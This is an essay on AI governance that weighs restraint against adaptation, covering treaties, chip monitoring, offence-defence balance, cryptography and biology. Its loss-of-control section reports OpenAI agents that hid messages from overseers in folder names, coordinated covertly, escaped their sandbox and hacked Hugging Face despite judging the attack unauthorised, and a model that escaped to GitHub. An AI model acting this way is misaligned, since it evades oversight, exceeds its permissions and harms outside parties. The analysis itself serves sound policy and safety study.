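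Iran's position shows how close a country can come to a forbidden capability before it has to decide whether to leave a treaty. The MIRI treaty has a similar weakness. It lets members keep their AI chips so that people can go on using existing AI, but a member could turn those chips to forbidden training soon after leaving. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that leading states would restrain themselves, because it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

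The START treaties bound the two leading nuclear powers. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both governments said they still kept to the numerical limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to take part.

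Limits can evidently outlast the inspections that support them, at least for a few years. AI limits are less likely to do so, because a state would gain more from extra capability than from extra warheads. New START's expiry is more worrying for Finke's plan. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties used the extension but had no replacement ready when it ran out. In November Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A five-year AI agreement with a two-year extension could also expire without a replacement if relations were bad in the seventh year.

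No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it. The United States now accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) argues that the lack of a formal verification system made cheating possible and undermined efforts to strengthen the treaty. An AI agreement that lacks inspections could fail in the same way, even if no country withdraws. Frontier training is easier to detect than a biological laboratory because it needs many chips and a lot of power, but this difference will shrink as training becomes more efficient.

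A long halt would also have to survive changes of government. A 20-year halt would span five American presidential elections. The United States has already left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined it and given notice that it would leave again.

The rules on withdrawal can favour the country that leaves or the countries that stay. Finke chose a four-month withdrawal period to help the country that leaves. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to compete and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of competing, he would omit the withdrawal clause. The MIRI treaty's 12-month period would mainly help the countries that stay, which would use the time to make sure the departing country gave up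 its chips.

Scher and colleagues describe stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of their draft agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's data centres, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Either measure would make withdrawal much less attractive, but it would also let a rival shut down a country's AI during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. That risk might deter a government from signing.

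### Losing the ability to enforce them

Governments might also become unable to enforce a limit even if they all wanted one. Barnett identifies 15 pathways to this outcome, sorts them into four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Owners defeat the monitoring | Authorities cannot find existing chips, or cannot track new ones | |
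| Limits on training | | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Training methods keep improving; new methods need far less computation |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | |

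The pathways in the last column all concern knowledge or computer files, which people can copy easily and cannot reliably destroy. Barnett considers the most obvious obstacles in 2026, such as governments' reluctance to admit inspectors, reversible. He therefore worries that leaders could come to support restraint only after technical progress had made it unachievable.

The pathways also reinforce one another. For example, if authorities lose track of chips, improvements in training methods become more dangerous because there are more unmonitored chips to use them on. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other pathways can lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition of such models includes those that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one.

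Deleting the model afterwards would not restore the earlier situation, because nobody could verify that every copy was gone. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material a plant has produced with the material still there, and a theft leaves a shortage. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors would have no shortage to find.

Tamper-proof records of every authorised copy would help but would not be enough, because someone could reconstruct the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer's own staff could do this much more easily than an outsider, and they might have the strongest motive. Surveillance that began when officials learned of the danger would also miss anything taken from the building earlier.

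Governments would then have to control how people used the model. They could search AI chips for forbidden activity or allow the chips to run only approved models, but either measure would have to cover clusters small enough to escape the MIRI treaty's monitoring. Even these measures might fail if the model could obtain computing power and copy itself without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that covers responses as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but he thinks even these might not work.

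The same problem affects a planned relaxation. If the parties raised a cap and a developer trained a dangerous model under the new limit, lowering the cap again would not eliminate the model. Raising the cap in small steps and testing models thoroughly after each step would reduce this risk, but would also delay the benefits of safe systems.

### Whether governments should act before the danger is clear

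Barnett finds no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should start early on measures that fall well short of a halt. Governments would require new chips to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep advanced chipmaking in a few places. They would also fund better monitoring, make developers report dangerous abilities and incidents, and begin exchanging information with China. Much of this would also help with pacing, since a government has to observe training before it can slow it.

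The lack of a visible threshold doesn't by itself justify acting now, because the same argument would have been just as good ten years ago. The case also depends on how much governments would have to give up to prepare. Suppose the ability to restrain AI would be worth 100 units if governments came to want it, and there is a 20% chance they will. If inaction this year carries a 10% chance of losing that ability, the expected loss is 2 units, so governments should be willing to give up as much as 2 units to prevent it. At a 1% chance the limit falls to 0.2 units, and at 50% it rises to 10. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which chance of loss is closest to the truth. Barnett's advice is therefore convincing for measures that require little sacrifice, such as recording where new chips go, which could be worthwhile even at the lowest figure. It gives much less support to measures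 that require a large sacrifice, such as banning research.

His recommendations would also do the most to address the pathways that are difficult but feasible to reverse. They would help governments find chips but would not slow the improvement of training methods, which he considers almost impossible to undo. Reporting requirements might give officials warning before a company trained a dangerous model, but only if the company could foresee what the model would do.

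AI now does so much AI research that, by Barnett's definition of a dangerous model, part of the window for early action may already have closed. Governments could still prevent the development of more capable models and keep existing ones from spreading, so early action would still be worthwhile, but it would preserve less than he hopes.

Emergency measures can also be hard to undo, because inspectorates acquire staff and budgets, and some companies and governments would benefit from keeping the limits. The American rules restricting nuclear information date from 1946, and a version is still in force. Finke expects that some actors might work to prolong an agreement after safe development had become possible, and he notes that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor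 training and track researchers. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

This reply is strongest against measures that give officials power over people. A legislature can still abolish an agency, however slowly, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Early action is therefore easier to justify where the measures are limited, as with tracking chips, and the effects of not acting are permanent. Research bans and compulsory interviews call for more caution.

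An end date for the whole agreement would help prevent powers from outlasting their purpose, but it would also make it easier to abandon limits that were still needed. Governments could avoid some of this trade-off by setting different terms for different measures. Powers over researchers could lapse every few years unless legislatures renewed them, while the chip register continued, because authorities that stopped tracking chips might never find them all again.

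## Whether society can withstand widely available capabilities

If restraint ends or never starts, dangerous capabilities will spread and people will have to rely on their defences. Those defences are more likely to work where protecting something takes fewer resources than attacking it.

### The balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. An open-weight model gives attackers and defenders the same new tool, so it matters how the balance changes as both get stronger. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled this for invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their simple models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

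When two armies are small, the defender cannot guard the whole border, and a larger invading force has more chances to find a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, the invading force has no gaps to find, whatever its size.

Software is similar, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The table shows how likely the attacker is to find at least one flaw that the defender misses.

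| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance if users install every repair | Attacker's chance if one repair in ten is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

Better AI lets both attackers and defenders search more thoroughly, which corresponds to moving down the rows of the table. Attackers do best in the middle rows. Very thorough searching eventually makes the program fairly safe, but only if users install the repairs. If users fail to install a tenth of them, the attacker still has a 65% chance of success even when the search is perfect.

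These numbers are invented, and real programs gain new flaws whenever someone adds code. The model also doesn't show how long the dangerous middle period lasts. It is a poor guide to biology, since people can't repair human bodies as quickly as they can patch software.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

For some technologies, defenders might never catch up. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far by luck rather than care, and points out that nobody can uninvent a technology. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

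He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways a technology could cause it.

| Type of vulnerability | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
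| Type 2a | Powerful states can cause it and have an incentive to | A nuclear first strike that seems safe |
| Type 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming |
| Type 0 | An invention has a danger that nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that goes wrong |

The hypothesis applies to a world like the present one, in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from acting, states cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and a few people would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them too. Adaptation mainly addresses Type 1, which covers misuse by terrorists. A race between states to build superintelligence is closer to Type 2a, and loss of control over an AI system could be Type 0.

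Adaptation to the first type fails if even one successful attack would be unbearable, many people can try, and no defence is nearly perfect. Suppose a dangerous ability reaches all eight billion people and one in a million attempts an attack with it. Defences that stop 99.9% of the 8,000 attempts would let eight through. A society could recover from eight attacks on hospitals, but not from eight that each killed a tenth of humanity. To have even a 50% chance of preventing every attack, the defences would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

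Critics can fairly object that people choose what to develop, so inventions are not random draws. One invention also changes the danger of the next. A pathogen that would have devastated the world in 1950 might do much less harm once scientists can redesign vaccines in weeks. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he recommends developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He also doesn't estimate how many black balls there are, so his hypothesis is more useful for identifying dangers than for judging how much to worry about them.

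In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch had already argued, more optimistically, that societies survive by gaining knowledge, and that slowing its growth leaves them helpless against dangers they haven't foreseen. This is a strong objection to stopping science in general, but a weaker one to delaying a single capability until a defence exists. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) makes the opposite criticism, that Bostrom's examples are too narrow. Manheim thinks complicated, tightly connected economies could collapse from many small failures without any black ball. If so, spare capacity would be worth paying for whatever happens with AI.

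### The Hugging Face intrusion

Cybersecurity is the best test of adaptation so far, because attackers and defenders both used advanced AI in 2026. The best-documented case began inside OpenAI, which in May and June was training research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked in isolated virtual computers without open internet access, but could fetch software packages through an internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on that server on 12 May. The agents gradually turned the server into a message board, and on 26 May one of them used the server to reach the internet.

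One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents overloaded the server. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another board, hiding messages in folder names.

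The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents that got stuck started looking for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

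Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the attack, but the company did not know who the intruder was. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To find out what had happened, they had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried commercial frontier models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

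The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software it offers to the public, though the agents had obtained some private data. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked its own models to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

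The defenders' use of GLM-5.2 is encouraging for supporters of open weights. The model was probably weaker than those behind the attack, but reconstructing an attack from a complete log is easier than carrying one out. Hugging Face also had AI engineers and powerful hardware ready, which a typical hospital does not. The agents had moved through its systems for a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

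Hugging Face advises other organisations to test a capable model on their own hardware before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI (2026) gave Hugging Face less restricted access to its models after the incident, and Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security workers in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in a test of 50 attack tasks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 at the level meant for defence and none at the level meant for authorised simulated attacks. The defensive level is supposed to cover work like Hugging Face's, but the test consisted of attack tasks, so it does not show whether the model would accept a log full of attack commands.

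### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

In June, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos, to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were of high or critical severity.

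A flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it, and the figures for repairs vary widely. The table combines results from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) and a November analysis by the security company VulnCheck.

| Software | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser | 271 found with Mythos | 271 |
| Companies' own code, checked with a public Claude model | Total not given | More than 2,100 in three weeks |
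| Open-source projects, May | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Open-source projects, November | 5,276 confirmed flaws on Anthropic's public list | 217 |

Companies control their own code and pay people to maintain it, so they repair flaws much faster than open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. A serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

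The November figure means maintainers had repaired about 4% of the confirmed flaws on the list. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 new repairs since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and Anthropic says its own count misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. Even if the true number of repairs were five times as high, about four in five of the confirmed flaws would still be open. In the model with ten flaws, missing one repair in ten cancelled most of the benefit of a thorough search.

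False alarms add to the work of fixing security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anthropic had reported in May that about 91% of the findings checked by then were real. One project is too small a sample to refute that figure, but the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims (Schneier, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

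VulnCheck also found that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. That could mean most of the flaws are unimportant, that defenders repaired the important ones in time, or that few attackers had a model good enough to exploit them. The third would be the most worrying, because more attackers would be able to exploit such flaws as similar models spread. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

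Glasswing has given large companies a useful head start, but it has done much less for the volunteers whose software those companies use. More money for maintainers would probably do more for security now than a better model for finding flaws.

### The December cryptography findings

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, provides a clearer example of an adaptation buffer. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, repairing one program will not remove them, and organisations have to switch to methods based on different mathematics.

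The companies promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack threatened a system in use.

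Defenders already had a replacement in post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. The new weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it. The US standards agency began looking for such methods in 2016 and finished the first standards in 2024. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already switching to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Willison, 2026).

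On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list the cryptography they use and plan to replace equipment they cannot upgrade, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The table shows the current main deadlines.

| Who is switching | Earlier deadline | Deadline in December 2026 |
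|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems sooner |
| US federal government | 2035 | 2030 |
| British organisations | 2031 for the highest priorities, 2035 for the rest | Unchanged |

The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that the American government had moved its deadline earlier in the year, before these findings came out. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms now in use, but considered its existing timetable sufficient. It said 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

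American officials gave seemingly conflicting assessments. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other bodies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Both could be true if the attacks are real but still too expensive or too limited for general use. Outsiders cannot check this while the details are secret.

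It is also unclear how long the buffer will last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third could. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by four to eight months, some developers may have models capable of similar work around the time OpenAI and Anthropic finish switching, and years before the governments' deadlines. The buffer could be longer if the discoveries also needed rare expertise.

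Slowing AI companies' cryptography research might not give society more time to prepare. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend this work, but both companies appeared to be continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). In their statement, the companies cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

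Even when defenders make good use of the time before a capability spreads, they cannot prevent all the harm. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and switching encryption methods today will not protect a medical record that someone copied last year. Encryption is also an unusually favourable case for adaptation, because researchers worried about quantum computers started work on the defence about ten years before AI made it urgent.

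### Biological weapons

Biological attacks, unlike cyberattacks, require physical work. Someone with the right information still needs materials and laboratory skill, so defenders can intervene at several points. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, health agencies can detect an outbreak early, and doctors can treat the sick. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make working biological weapons. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas.

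AI models could reduce the need for expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. AI made them an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

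AI seems to help much more with written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without on tasks they could do at a computer. Together, the two trials suggest that a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices. But both used models from 2025, and today's are much more capable.

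Small improvements can also compound. If AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. Defences compound in the same way. A screening rule that stopped 90% of attempts at one step would more than cancel that increase.

Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several companies added safeguards against these risks to new models, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Such safeguards protect much less once a model's weights are public.

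The number of people able to carry out a biological attack is probably still small, but a single success could do far more harm than most cyberattacks because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has finished. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, even though the first vaccines arrived within a year. Bostrom's conditions for the failure of adaptation are therefore most likely to apply in biology. This is a good reason to delay, even briefly, the open release of models that are especially useful for such attacks, and to invest now in treatments that work against many pathogens.

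### Loss of control

Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument because people have long experience of new technologies that make criminals more powerful, but no experience of machines more capable than people. The timing also differs, because an AI system that escapes control already has the ability that defenders would need time to prepare for. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype, so the outside world had no time to prepare.

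OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour partly to their training, which had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents also rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the secret code they needed but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking for days without improving their scores.

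Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then went ahead. One hesitated for this reason until another posted an order to proceed, with a six-minute deadline. Agents also divided up the work and adopted one another's goals, although OpenAI had set them separate tasks.

The incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", shows that capable agents can get around technical controls, cooperate without permission and attack outsiders without being asked. The day before its admission, OpenAI had also announced that another unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

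These incidents are weaker evidence that AI will try to take over, because the Hugging Face agents were acting to get test answers rather than lasting power. OpenAI had also reduced the agents' safeguards. According to the company's report, quoted by CyberScoop, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That may still not be enough for systems that people use constantly. If one run in 10,000 would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would leave about one attack per million runs.

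Defences built against human attackers helped. Hugging Face closed flaws and replaced credentials, as it would have done against a criminal gang, and contained the intrusion before anyone there knew that no person was directing it. DNA screening would similarly block a dangerous order whether a person or an AI agent placed it.

Other defences work only against people. The threat of prison may deter a hacker but not an AI agent, although the law can still punish a careless developer. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the attack, but a monitoring model trained similarly to the attacking agents might share their faults, a problem that human attackers rarely cause. The agents accepted goals from one another in July, so defenders cannot assume that a monitoring model would resist persuasion.

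Toner thinks defenders could protect themselves to some extent, in some cases, by always using the newest model against attackers with older ones. This does not help if the newest model itself has escaped.

Resilience is most useful against systems of roughly today's ability, which still make mistakes that give them away. In the July incident, the agents crashed a server and interfered with one another's attacks. A much more capable system might avoid such mistakes and find weaknesses that human attackers had missed. Repaired software and stocks of medicine would leave it fewer ways to cause harm, but nobody knows whether they would be enough. OpenAI's response to the incident included some restraint. It locked away the model's weights, delayed frontier training runs, and said it would slow the development of new capabilities when its safeguards could not keep up.

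## What each outcome costs in liberty, concentrated power and forgone benefits

Either outcome could work as its supporters intend and last for decades, yet still have serious drawbacks. Restraint gives officials power over a general-purpose technology and delays any benefits more advanced AI would bring. Adaptation leaves people exposed to attacks, which governments may respond to with surveillance, and it does less than restraint to slow the shift of work and decisions from people to AI.

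### What people would have to give up

In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of extraordinary government intervention. First, the government acts on harm it expects rather than harm that has happened. Second, the burden falls on people other than those who would do the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. Third, officials act alone, perhaps by emergency declaration, instead of through ordinary lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if something less restrictive would also work.

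Applied to four measures, the test gives mixed results.

| Measure | Acts on expected harm | Burdens people who would not do the harm | Bypasses ordinary lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House ban on foreigners using Mythos and Fable | Yes | Yes: Anthropic and its foreign customers | Yes |
| MIRI treaty | Yes | Partly: most chip owners and researchers | No, if legislatures approve it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Partly: developers of safe advanced systems | No |
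| Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | Yes | Yes: mostly honest laboratories | No, if a law requires it |

Kapoor and Narayanan support better DNA screening, although it has two of the test's marks. The test therefore can't decide much unless we also judge how heavy each burden is. The test also fits misuse better than loss of control, because a company that lost control of its own system would be directly responsible for the harm.

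Kapoor and Narayanan's more worrying argument is that demands for control would keep growing. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention. But open-weight models and paid access to closed ones put similar abilities within most people's reach a few months later, so a government determined to prevent misuse would have to restrict those too. It might then license each release, and eventually decide which research people could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict where researchers may travel. AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, and each new one could bring another demand for emergency powers.

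The MIRI treaty at least defines its limits. But it already includes required approval for mid-sized training runs, restrictions on research and monitoring of researchers, which supports the prediction that serious enforcement would be far-reaching.

Governments have sometimes retreated from controls of this kind. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also give an opposite example, in which terrorist attacks with dynamite led the FBI to expand surveillance. That example counts against adaptation as well as restraint, because if a dangerous capability spreads and people use it to kill, voters may demand far more surveillance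 than an inspectorate for data centres would have needed.

Supporters of restraint reply that frontier training needs so much hardware that inspectors can watch a few large sites and leave everyone else alone. This is a good reply for now, and Carlsmith (2026) accepts much of it in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, finds monitoring computing power somewhat frightening, but much less so than the surveillance a government would need to be confident that nobody was secretly working on better training methods.

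The reply gets weaker as training needs less computation. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The MIRI treaty would let people keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring. After four halvings, one chip could do the work of 16, so a government that wanted the same protection would have to monitor anyone with a single H100, which costs about $30,000. Four halvings would take 32 months at the central estimate, and between 20 months and nearly five years across the range. Restrictions on research could delay this, but authorities would then have to monitor people as well as machines. Surveillance would therefore be fairly narrow for the first few years of a halt, but no longer narrow by its third decade.

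Pacing avoids this widening search as long as its limits apply only to the frontier.

### Who would hold power under restraint

A regulator can approve or reject a technology without owning it. Carlsmith's example is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but leaves building them to several competing manufacturers. He thinks domestic AI regulation could work similarly. A company would submit evidence that its next system was safe, and officials with no stake in the AI race would review it confidentially.

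This arrangement is much harder to copy between rival states. Suppose an American company wants to train a system above an agreed limit. To show that the system would be safe, it might have to reveal its training methods to an international body with Chinese staff. The US government would expect those methods to reach the Chinese government, and perhaps to end up in a secret Chinese project. The Chinese government would have the same worry about American staff.

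The two governments could then share their methods, which would erase the leader's advantage and make a single joint project more likely. They could refuse to approve anything, which would turn pacing into a halt. Or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the others and approve only its own systems. Carlsmith worries most about this last possibility, even if the dominant country or coalition is democratic. AI-assisted inspectors who reveal only their verdict might help governments avoid these outcomes, but nobody has shown that rival governments would trust them.

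A halt needs such a body less because there is little to approve. It could still favour whoever was ahead when it began. Under the MIRI treaty, the owners of models above the ceiling could keep running them, and nobody could train a new competitor. Open-weight models would limit this advantage, since anyone with enough chips could still use them. The companies with the best closed models would keep their lead over the open ones, possibly for decades.

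Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if a pause exempted national security, work would move from civilian companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups. The MIRI draft does not exempt military sites, but it would check them less strictly, which would leave some of this risk in place. Bostrom also fears that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push politics toward totalitarianism.

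Restraint could also shift power between countries. If democracies regulated themselves and authoritarian states did not, or if a pause gave authoritarian states time to catch up, those states could gain lasting dominance. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. A limit that held every country at its existing level of AI capability would largely avoid it, but only if every country complied.

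Unrestrained development could concentrate power at least as severely as restraint, because one company or government might win the race. More time might help legislatures and courts adapt before that happened. Carlsmith notes that a government with no fear of losing control of AI could still have reason to join an agreement if it feared a rival's military supremacy. He does not try to settle whether restraint would concentrate power more than racing would, and the answer depends heavily on how the restraint is designed.

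He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making the rules expire unless governments renew them, and requiring transparency. A right to leave would also help. Finke proposes a four-month notice period, which is shorter than about 70% of those in a sample of 86 international agreements, so a member that thought the body was abusing its powers could leave fairly quickly. But each of these safeguards also makes restraint easier to abandon.

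### Who would hold power if capabilities spread

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the model, but not the chips to run it. Suppose a firm pays its clerks $5 million a year, then replaces them with a free open-weight model running on chips it rents for $1 million a year. The clerks lose $5 million in wages, the chip owners receive $1 million, and the firm saves $4 million. If the firm has competitors, much of that saving may reach its customers through lower prices. If only a few companies own the chips, they can raise the rent towards $5 million and keep most of the gain. Open models protect people from a monopoly on models, but the division of wealth still depends on who owns the chips.

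Kapoor and Narayanan expect any such shift to be slow, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators first. The writer Derek Thompson disagrees with them about safety but agrees on this, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are reasonable evidence about the first few years of widespread AI use, but weak evidence about what happens after 30 years of adaptation.

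Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and other parts of society through small steps, without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system. This loss would be harder to measure. Each step might look sensible. For example, a company might let AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses better, and its competitors might follow. A government that gets most of its taxes from automated firms, and uses machines for most of its police work, has less need of its citizens' cooperation. People might still vote and shop, but institutions would have fewer reasons to serve them.

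Ordinary resilience offers little protection because there is no attack to repel. A society could patch its software and stop every epidemic, yet still give up control of its decisions.

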